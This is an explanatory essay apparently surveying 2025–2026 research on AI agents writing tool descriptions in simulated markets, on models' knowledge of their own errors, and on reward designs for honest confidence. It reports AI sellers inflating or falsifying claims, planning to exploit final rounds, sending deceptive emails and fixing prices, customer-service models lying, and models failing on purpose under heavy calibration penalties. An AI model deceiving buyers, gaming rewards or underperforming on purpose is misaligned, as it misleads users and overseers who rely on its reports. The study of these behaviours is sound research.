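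Before the market opened, they ran every tool on every product and recorded which fields it returned. The best Amazon tool answered 92% of the questions and four tools answered none. A buyer who chose at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one who always chose a suitable tool would succeed 98%. For Instagram, where the targets were 30 accounts, the figures were 35% and 94%.

Each tool had its own seller agent, which received the vendor's original description, the inputs the tool accepts and one real output record. The seller also saw all ten current descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool in the previous round. Its only objective was to be selected more often in the next round, and its instructions did not mention honesty. It could keep its description or rewrite it in at most 300 characters.

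The buyers were Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. They saw only the descriptions, in random order, and chose one tool for each question. They started fresh on each question, so they never learned from a bad choice. The first of the 20 rounds used the vendors' own descriptions, and the sellers could rewrite them before each later round. Combining two platforms, two buyers and five seller models gave 20 markets.

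### Honesty and accuracy

A false description can come from dishonesty or from poor information, and Tang and colleagues measured the two separately. For each tool t, let K_t be the fields its description claims, E_t the fields in the output record its seller saw, and D_t the fields the tool returned for at least half of the targets. Then, for n = 10 tools,

u = (1/n) Σ |K_t \ E_t| and o = (1/n) Σ |K_t \ D_t|,

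where |A \ B| is the number of items in A that are not in B. The first measure, u, is the average number of claims per description that the seller's own evidence contradicts, and stands for dishonesty. The second, o, is the average number of claims that the tool usually fails to deliver, and stands for inaccuracy.

Suppose a seller claims that its tool returns ratings and bestseller ranks. The one record the seller saw includes a rank but no rating, while the tool returned a rating for 20 of the 30 products and a rank for only 6. The claim about ratings counts in u but not in o, because it was true but the seller had no evidence for it. The claim about ranks counts in o but not in u, because the seller's record supported it but the tool returned no rank for most products.

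The measure u tracks dishonesty imperfectly. A field may be missing from a record only because that product lacks it, and a seller may have trusted the vendor's original description. Two tools never returned a usable record, so every field their sellers claimed counted as unsupported. But all five models worked from the same evidence, so these flaws can't easily explain a large difference between them.

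### Mild and severe inflation

Claims grew in all 20 markets, but buyers were worse off in only four. The table shows the percentage of questions for which the buyer chose a tool that could answer, averaged over the last five rounds.

| Seller model | Amazon, Claude Code | Amazon, Codex | Instagram, Claude Code | Instagram, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (vendors' own descriptions) | 88 | 89 | 74 | 80 |
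| Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 91 | 92 | 78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93 | 83 | 89 | 92 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90 | 87 | 75 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 29 | 40 | 40 |

Under the first four models, the descriptions became less accurate but hardly less honest. On Amazon, the average number of claims that the tool usually failed to meet rose from 0.4 in the vendors' descriptions to between 0.9 and 1.6. Claims that contradicted the seller's evidence rose only from 0.5 to at most 0.8. Most of the new errors seem to have been fields that the seller had seen in its record but that the tool did not return for most products. For example, a tool that covers only bestsellers might return a full record for one of them and nothing for an ordinary product. A seller that has seen only the full record and assumes the others are like it is being careless rather than inventing fields.

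Buyers often did better with these descriptions than with the originals. Some vendors had vaguely promised complete data, and the sellers mostly replaced those promises with named fields, which help a buyer looking for something specific, such as an account's follower count. Competing for attention partly improved the information in this market because buyers with specific questions found specific descriptions appealing.

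Under DeepSeek, the most capable Amazon tool's share of choices fell from about 63% to 21%. The choices it lost went to other tools that could answer the questions, and buyers still succeeded almost as often as before.

The Gemini sellers made many more unsupported claims. Their final descriptions averaged 4.7 each on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram, about half of everything they claimed. A second AI judge, from another company, produced the same counts. The sellers also copied wording from the descriptions of the tools buyers had chosen most, until in one Amazon round six of the ten descriptions opened with the same sentence. Buyers then took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions. The list was in random order, so their choices were little better than chance, and between a quarter and two fifths of the questions went to tools that could answer almost none of them.

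The market rewarded false claims about the database of sellers' contact details. The database could not answer any question, and no buyer chose it while its description was accurate. In one market, its Gemini seller began describing it as a product scraper in round four, and buyers chose it up to 53 times a round. Twice the seller went back to describing it as a database of sellers, and both times sales stopped until the seller described it like the product tools again. The Claude seller of the same tool sold nothing, and its final description began by saying that the tool covered sellers, "not products".

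Other evidence suggests that AI buyers are poor at protecting themselves through scepticism. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between pairs of tools. Adding praise such as "world-class" raised a tool's share of the choices by about 43 percentage points, at least as much as adding a checkable specification did. When the two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. In a less controlled test of five models, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed only one model's choices.

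### Where the restraint came from

The sellers had the same incentive and instructions in every market. The theory of cheap talk predicts that descriptions in such a market will stop carrying information, and Akerlof's theory predicts that good products will then earn nothing for their quality. This nearly happened with Gemini 3.8 Flash. It did not happen with the other four models, although the market's rules allowed it, so the restraint must have come from the sellers themselves. Their restraint had the same role as people's reluctance to lie in Kartik's theory.

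This restraint depends on instructions as well as on the model. Tang and colleagues reran the Amazon market for ten rounds with an added sentence telling sellers to describe only what their tool returned. Over the last five rounds, unsupported claims by Gemini sellers fell from 3.9 to 0.8 per description, and buyers' success rose from 41% to 94%. When they instead told sellers that their revenue depended entirely on being selected, unsupported claims rose to 5.4 and success fell to 30%. GPT-5.6 Sol's buyers succeeded 92% or 93% of the time under all three instructions. Gemini 3.8 Flash could evidently describe its tools accurately, but it needed an instruction to do so that vendors have little reason to give.

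Individual models may differ less than these markets do. Each market contained ten copies of one model, and every copy could see what the others had written, so the rest could imitate the first inflated descriptions. Copying can't fully explain the difference, since the Gemini sellers' unsupported claims began to rise with the first rewrites. Nobody has tested a mixed market. A Claude seller among nine Gemini sellers might stay accurate and lose its customers, or start to copy the other sellers.

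The market also had no reputations or prices. A real buyer whose tool returned nothing could try another and leave a bad review, so the fall to near chance is probably worse than it would be in an ordinary store. Prices would give sellers another way to compete, but it might not be safer. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a price war in which 87% of the firms run by Gemini 3 Flash went bankrupt and none of those run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

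### Ratings and stronger pressure

In a simulated market where GPT-4o played every buyer and seller, ratings did not stop sellers from lying (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*). A seller earned $4 on a good item, $1 on a poor item described honestly and $6 on a poor item advertised as good. Buyers discovered the true quality after paying and could then rate the seller. Sellers made an average of 46 false sales per run, about 13% of the total. When the researchers asked about their plans, every seller's answer included a plan to exploit the final rounds, when a bad rating no longer matters.

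In a second version, a seller could stake $8 on a claim and lose the money if a buyer showed that the claim was false. False sales then fell to 14 per run, or 3%. The exact rates mean little, because they changed a lot with the set-up. For example, with ratings alone, sellers made only 7 to 10 false sales per run when they could exchange messages, some of which described financial trouble.

Requests for honesty have also worked less reliably with other models than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four older models write listings for products from real catalogues. Each seller saw some of a product's true attributes and its rivals' listings. When the instructions asked sellers to be honest but also pressed them to compete, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were false. The researchers tried six wordings of the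 honesty request, and none worked reliably across the models.

Several differences could explain this. The models were older, and the pressure to win was stronger than in the Toolflation rerun. The measure is also harsher because it ignores the true attributes that a seller repeated, so a listing with ten true attributes and one invented one would score 100%. These sellers also had no evidence for anything they added, whereas Tang's sellers could name more fields by reading their record. The invented attributes did attract buyers. When AI buyers saw the same product with and without one invented feature, even the most sceptical model preferred the false listing about 80% of the time.

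*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports the bleakest figures. Ying, Dai and colleagues had six leading models from autumn 2025 bid for invented contracts, giving them the sole goal of winning and not mentioning deception. GPT-4o compared the bids with each bidder's private profile and found at least one false claim in between 84% and 94% of them. The lies rarely succeeded, as no model won more than 10% of the contracts. One false claim was enough for a bid to count as deceptive, a standard that some of the mildly inflated tool descriptions would also fail.

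### Lies, mistakes and overconfidence

None of these figures shows that a seller knew its claim was false. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) looked for such knowledge in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. Thirteen models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year, told only to operate profitably. Of the 2,583 emails they sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices, and about two thirds of these emails contained a false claim. A model was more likely to send such an email to a business that had recently sent it one, which resembles the copying among Gemini's sellers.

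Many of the false claims look like carelessness. They included 137 about past payments, all of which the sender could have checked in its bank records. In 73% of these cases, it had read those records within the previous simulated day. An AI judge read summaries of the models' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims and did not confirm intent to mislead in any of them. But the summaries may omit such intent, and the same judge found knowing misrepresentation behind 69 emails that had looked innocent.

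The rate of bad emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across the models. It varied much more between models from the same company than between companies, so the Toolflation result is a poor guide to other versions of Gemini.

Models also vary in restraint when they know the truth. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that a model could tell what a customer was owed, then gave it a business reason to refuse but no instruction to lie. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in about 53% of cases. Yet in Toolflation, the sellers running a different version of DeepSeek were among the restrained ones. Good behaviour in one commercial role may not carry over to another.

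A model can also win business by unintentionally overstating its abilities. For *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chance of completing each of 93 programming tasks, then calculated the lowest price each could afford to bid. Failure carried a $2 penalty, so a model that estimated a higher chance of success could bid less. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 both completed 80.6% of the tasks. Gemini's average estimate was 92.9%, and it won 84.6% of its simulated auctions, while GPT-5.2's average estimate was 63.2%, and it won 5.4%.

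## Whether a model knows how good its own answer is

In MarketBench, Gemini was more confident than GPT-5.2 but did not complete more tasks. A model's confidence can still help someone choose among its own answers, but only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

Suppose a model gets 60 out of 100 questions right but cannot tell which ones, and it words half of its right answers and half of its wrong answers firmly. Its firm answers are then right 60% of the time, the same as the rest. If raters like firm wording, training might raise the share of firm answers from 50% to 90% among right and wrong answers alike. The firm answers would still be right only 60% of the time. Sellers in the theory of signal jamming also exaggerate without knowing their own quality.

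If a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, its wording can be a useful sign of accuracy, which training can weaken. Suppose it words 80% of its right answers firmly but only 20% of its wrong ones, and its firm answers are right 86% of the time. The same training would raise those shares to 97% of right answers and 69% of wrong ones, and its firm answers would then be right only 68% of the time.

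A model may be able to predict its own errors, but no better than an outsider could. In that case it has no private information in the strict sense, unlike the owner of a used car. An honest hedge would still help a reader who cannot judge the answer, even if another model could have given the same warning. But a developer would not have to rely on the model's stated confidence, because a second model could check it.

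### Predicting errors

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models of up to 52 billion parameters before ChatGPT was released. In one method, a model wrote an answer, was shown it again and gave the probability that it was true. In another, the researchers trained a model to estimate its chance of answering correctly from the question alone. They had it answer each trivia question 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the training target.

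Researchers often judge such estimates by AUROC. This is the probability that the model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Random estimates score 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. AUROC ignores the level of the estimates, so a model that gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would score 1 despite being badly calibrated.

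The largest model scored 0.864 on new trivia questions. With training on trivia alone, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.624 on mathematical word problems. Its estimates responded sensibly to new information. It gave itself an 18% chance of correctly naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame opened in 2013, and 78% when given a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

Most of these models had not been through RLHF. The ones trained with RLHF looked poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed this on several tests by changing one setting that controls how spread out a model's probabilities are. RLHF had apparently distorted how confident the models were in their answers more than how they ranked those answers.

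Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, asked seven open models whether they could answer a question correctly. They scored these self-assessments by AUROC, which measures how well they separate the questions a model gets right from those it gets wrong, with 0.5 being chance. The AUROC was 0.519 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 0.819 for the largest, with 32 billion. After the researchers taught the models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but the AUROC fell in six of them. In the worst case, the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 12 percentage points while the AUROC dropped from 0.739 to 0.519. Further training on the self-assessments reversed these declines. Training a model to answer more questions therefore does not automatically improve its estimate of which ones it can answer.

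Writing out its reasoning can also make a model more certain. Fu and colleagues interrupted Qwen2.5-7B at successive points as it worked on mathematics problems and asked whether it could solve them. The more it had written, the closer its answers came to a definite yes or no. But the researchers compared these answers with the model's own final verdict, not with whether its solution was right, so the model may have become more certain without becoming more accurate.

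### Whether an outsider could predict them as well

Some questions are hard for every model, so a model can have a good AUROC without self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues tried to separate self-knowledge from general difficulty by taking two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text and looking at trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. The first model's average estimate of its chance of being right was 46.3% on the questions only it got right and 40.8% on those only the other got right. For the second model, the figures were 47.7% and 40.9%. These gaps of about six points would be hard to explain if the estimates had reflected only general difficulty.

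Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion with larger models. Using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, they trained Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (72 billion) to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

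That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, and a predictor that always guessed "correct" would have done about as well as either model. The results are more informative when the predictors could also see the answers. Qwen then predicted both models' correctness better than Llama did, even for Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly.

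Training on records of past performance also helped. Xiao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the right and wrong answers of eight models. Its predictions were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those of predictors each trained on one model's record, with the same amount of training overall. It predicted its own base model's correctness better than a copy trained only on that model's answers (83.4% compared with 81.4%). Llama 3 had an AUROC of 0.584 when judging its own answers without any such training, while the much smaller trained predictor scored 0.849 on the same task. The predictor used the wording of an answer as well as its content, so the text contained clues to correctness that were mostly not reflected in Llama's own judgements.

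Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that ordinary tests hide what a model knows about its own correctness. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state, the numbers it computes as it processes a question. One probe predicted whether a model's answer was correct from that model's own internal state, and others predicted it from the internal states of different models given the same question. The main comparison covered Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each.

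On the full tests, a model's own state gave no consistent advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. If Llama and Gemma mostly know the same facts, a probe that detects whether Gemma knows a fact will usually predict Llama's answer too. Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

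On these disputed questions, a model's own state predicted its correctness better than outside probes did, for all three models on all three factual tests. It closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. In mathematics, outside probes did as well or better. A likely reason is that a model's success at recalling a fact depends on what it happened to retain from its training text, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem is visible in the problem. In the factual tests, the advantage was absent in the model's early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits this explanation.

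The 5% advantage is even smaller than it sounds. In an analysis that added a 32-billion-parameter model, most of the significant differences in AUROC were between 0.015 and 0.034. The reported figures imply that the three smaller models' own states scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on the disputed factual questions, compared with roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full factual tests. The design may also enlarge the difference, because on a disputed question any information in the outside model's states about its own success pushes its probe towards the wrong prediction, in addition to the probe's lack of information about the other model. This could happen only if models had some information specific to themselves, so it casts doubt on the size of the advantage rather than its existence.

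Xiao and colleagues' claim that models have little self-knowledge therefore needs qualifying for factual questions, but it remains a good practical guide, because most of a model's ability to predict its errors comes from information that other models share. Both studies used small or mid-sized open models, and the largest models may differ.

A model's statements about itself may not draw on even the little private information it has. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) asked 21 open models, with up to 405 billion parameters, which of two sentences was better English. They then compared the replies with the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than those of a very similar model. The experiments covered grammar and word prediction, so they are only indirect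 evidence about factual errors.

### What models say without being asked

Most users never ask for a probability and see only the hedges in a model's answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, counted hedges in answers from five open models, including Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions in full and again with an essential detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

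The models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and their error rate rose from 39.1% on the full questions to 52.0% on the incomplete ones. Wrong answers contained a hedge 27.3% of the time on the incomplete questions and 22.3% on the full ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Across both versions, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge.

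Hedges gave some indication of whether an answer was wrong. They appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, and hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. But if we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, there is a 70% chance that both or neither are hedged. There is a 22% chance that only the wrong one is hedged and an 8% chance that only the right one is. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of about 0.57. Sadi and colleagues report 0.56, using a scale that also distinguishes emphatic answers from plain ones.

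The set-up may have discouraged hedging. The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", and ran them with the lowest reasoning setting or none. They also did not count words such as "likely" as hedges, and their two raters agreed only moderately on this measure until they reread the definitions and scored it again. The share of wrong answers without a hedge varied a good deal between models, from 60.8% for Gemma 4 to 82.5% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super.

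### Why guessing pays

Raters' dislike of hedges is one reason a model might express less uncertainty than it should. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives another that does not depend on raters' preferences. It compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with a 10% chance of being right expects 0.1 points from a guess and none from a blank. Similarly, a model that always guesses will score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

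In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same four researchers prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes. Only one of the ten popular evaluations they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. Developers choose models and training methods partly by their scores on such evaluations. An automatic check used as a reward can also teach a model to guess, even if it measures correctness perfectly, because "I don't know" fails the check just as a wrong answer does.

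This argument explains guessing better than it explains missing hedges. A grader who looks only for the right date would give full marks to "I think it was 30 September", so right-or-wrong grading doesn't penalise the words "I think". Models more likely learn to drop them from human raters and reward models.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points and declining costs nothing, a model with probability p of being right expects

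p − (1 − p) · L

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, the thresholds are 75% and 90%.

Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 short factual questions each, with such rules stated in the prompts. All four models declined more often as the stakes rose, but not often enough. At the 75% and 90% thresholds, each scored worse than a model that declined every question.

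Yet comparing a model's own answers gave good evidence of which ones were wrong. In another version of the test, each model answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Without this check, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly and about 44% wrongly. With it, GPT-5 answered 42% correctly and 14% wrongly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the check reduced right answers from 37% to 34% and wrong ones from about 30% to 20%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because it lowered the number of correct answers for all four models.

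Other errors may leave no such trace. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern it could learn.

### How well newer models state their confidence

Some leading models do well when asked to give their confidence as a number. For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise calculations, single words from well-known books and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The researchers used the Brier score, which is the squared penalty from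 the rain forecasts, averaged over all the questions. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence gives a score of 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had a minute per question and internet access (0.105). Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. If it had reported 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored about 0.143, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude was slightly underconfident on every type of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest random guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same generation as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored worst, at 0.367. The test is small and had only one human participant, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

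*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) finds a similar contrast between somewhat newer models answering questions from evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in nearly all its answers. With clean evidence, its answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its estimates more widely. It was close to calibrated with clean evidence and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

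Models can be extremely overconfident on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13 that were badly stated or already solved. The model's average estimate for the remaining 87 was 61.7%, which implies about 54 successes, but it settled nine (10.3%).

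The estimates still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for a precise AUROC, and several relied on the same argument. Overconfidence was also likely because the model picked problems by its own estimates, and so would tend to pick those it had overrated. But selection alone can hardly explain a shortfall of 45 successes. According to Khaitan and colleagues, the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

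### Three cases

A model's stated confidence can match the quality of its answer, as it largely did for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on ConfidenceBench. Readers can then use that confidence as a rough guide to how good the answer is. Rewarding confident wording does the most damage in this case, because it can destroy information that readers could have relied on.

A model's estimates of its own accuracy can be far too high but still rank its answers usefully, as GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's did with the conjectures. A reader with a record of past results can correct for consistent overestimates. For example, the model settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89%, so a mathematician might read "80%" as around 40%. Xiao and colleagues made the same kind of correction to a predictor that ranked answers well on an unfamiliar test but gave the wrong probabilities. Results from 5%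 of the new test were enough to do this. But the correction cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if a model reports 98% for almost everything.

A model may be unable to judge how good its own answer is. The smallest Qwen2.5 model could barely predict which questions it would get right, and the 3-billion-parameter model lost most of that ability when it learned new facts. Discounting the model's confidence doesn't help in these cases, because it is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The reader has to check the answer or find a better-informed judge.

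The same model can belong to different cases on different tasks, and its wording may convey less about an answer's reliability than the model could report if asked. GPT-5 would have avoided two thirds of its wrong answers by declining whenever two attempts disagreed, but a user who asks once sees only the first attempt. A developer can try to train the model to express doubt when its attempts would disagree. If the model has no information about its errors, training can make it hedge more often but can't teach it which answers to hedge.

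## Rewards designed to make accuracy pay

Training will teach a model to report how likely its answers are to be wrong only if honest reports earn more reward than bluffing. Developers can arrange this by changing how they score stated confidence, correcting the reward model, giving raters better information, or changing the terms on which models compete.

### Scoring stated confidence

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right and must state its confidence along with its answer. A right-or-wrong reward pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model earns 0.6 on average whether it says 60% or 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from that reward. A right answer with stated confidence q then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q². If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

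p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right. If p is 60%, a stated confidence of 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, compared with 0.27 for 90% and 0.20 for 100%. When q equals p, the average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

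Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of those passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without the evidence it needed. The table also covers six tests that the model was not trained on. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

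| Test | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests | None (before training) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| | Right or wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| | With Brier penalty | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier penalty fixed much of this with almost no loss of accuracy. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered the error in its confidence on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward mattered far more than the prompt. But the model trained with the penalty still had a large error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and it sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory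 answers.

A second model can do part of this job. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict which of the ordinary model's answers were right, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.07. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, such a classifier sorted right answers from wrong ones better than the model trained with the Brier penalty did (AUROC 0.78 versus 0.67). On unfamiliar tests, the classifier did worse than the model's own confidence.

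### When wrong answers pay

The balance between the two parts of this reward matters. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that has probability p of being right and honestly reports it loses p(1 − p) on average, or 0.24 when p is 60%. It would lose nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

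A correctness reward does not stop a model from gaining by failing on purpose if the penalty is too heavy. When the Brier penalty counts double, an honest attempt with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. At p = 30%, the expected reward is −0.12 for trying and 0 for failing on purpose.

Tan and colleagues found both effects in Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters). With the Brier penalty alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four of their datasets. The table shows the results with the correctness reward added, on their version of HotpotQA with missing passages.

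| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| With double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost more than half of its right answers to hard questions but only about a sixth of its right answers to easy ones, as the theory predicts. The effect was erratic elsewhere, with accuracy hardly changing on one mathematics dataset and falling to zero on another. Some of the deliberate failures were answers such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, which a user might prefer to a guess, but the model also gave up on easy questions it could have answered.

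Tan and colleagues show that a reward that makes honest confidence optimal is safe if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one when both are given with zero confidence. With a Brier penalty of weight k, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one 0, so any weight up to 1 is safe. A logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, so it fails this test at every weight, although a small weight did no damage in practice.

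The safe rewards are closely related to the exam rules of Kalai and colleagues, which penalise wrong answers more heavily as the confidence threshold rises. A model that states 70% confidence is in effect answering in every exam with a threshold below 70% and declining to answer in the rest. Its reward is a weighted average of its results in all these exams. Damani and colleagues' reward is one such average, which gives more weight to exams with low thresholds.

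A simpler scheme gives a fixed reward for "I don't know". Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable reward r for declining. A model should then answer only when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2, which is 65% for r = 0.3. On questions from medical entrance exams, that setting cut the wrong answers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers fell from 67.5% to 48%.

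The same setting led Granite, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM, to decline every question. This was close to the best it could do. With r = 0, Granite had answered about a fifth of the questions, getting 15% of the total right and 6% wrong. The same answers would have earned 0.32 per question with r = 0.3, while declining everything earned 0.30. The test had only about 100 questions, but the result shows how a reward for declining to answer can make a weak model useless.

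Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to decline if the model hardly ever declines before training, because training can only reinforce answers that the model already gives. Granite declined 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training with r = −0.25 and none afterwards. It did learn to decline when Jha and colleagues, before reinforcement learning, trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know".

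All these rewards require someone to know the right answer during training. When nobody does, the developer has to use a reward model instead.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction to a reward model that stops training from increasing sycophancy. When a user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every answer that endorses it, where

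λ = (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative.

Here m₁ is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. If every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, then λ is 0.5, and the model agrees as often after training as before. In the earlier example where 5% of the corrections were unusually clear, λ is about 0.33 at β = 1. At β = 2 it is zero, because training already reduces agreement.

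This penalty produces the policy closest to the result of ordinary training among those that don't increase sycophancy. The language model therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else it would learn from the reward model. But the penalty does not reduce any sycophancy the model had before this training began.

The developer also needs to know which beliefs are false and to have a detector that reliably recognises agreement. Agreement is often implicit, as when an answer accepts a false premise without comment. Suppose a model initially agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the detector misses 30% of those answers because the agreement is implicit. If agreement scores 0.5 more than correction and detected agreement is penalised by 0.5, the model ends up agreeing about 27% of the time at β = 2 and 92% of the time at β = 10. At β = 10, almost all of that agreement is implicit.

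Shapira and colleagues point to a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward, which made the outputs of best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. OpenAI's use of a sycophancy score in training GPT-5 is further evidence that penalties of this kind can work. Neither Papadatos and Freedman nor OpenAI tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the model's other abilities than a cruder one.

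### Correcting one bias can feed another

Penalizing one kind of appeal leaves the others in place, and the model may learn to rely on them more. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) with Skywork-Llama as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were correct (AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change.

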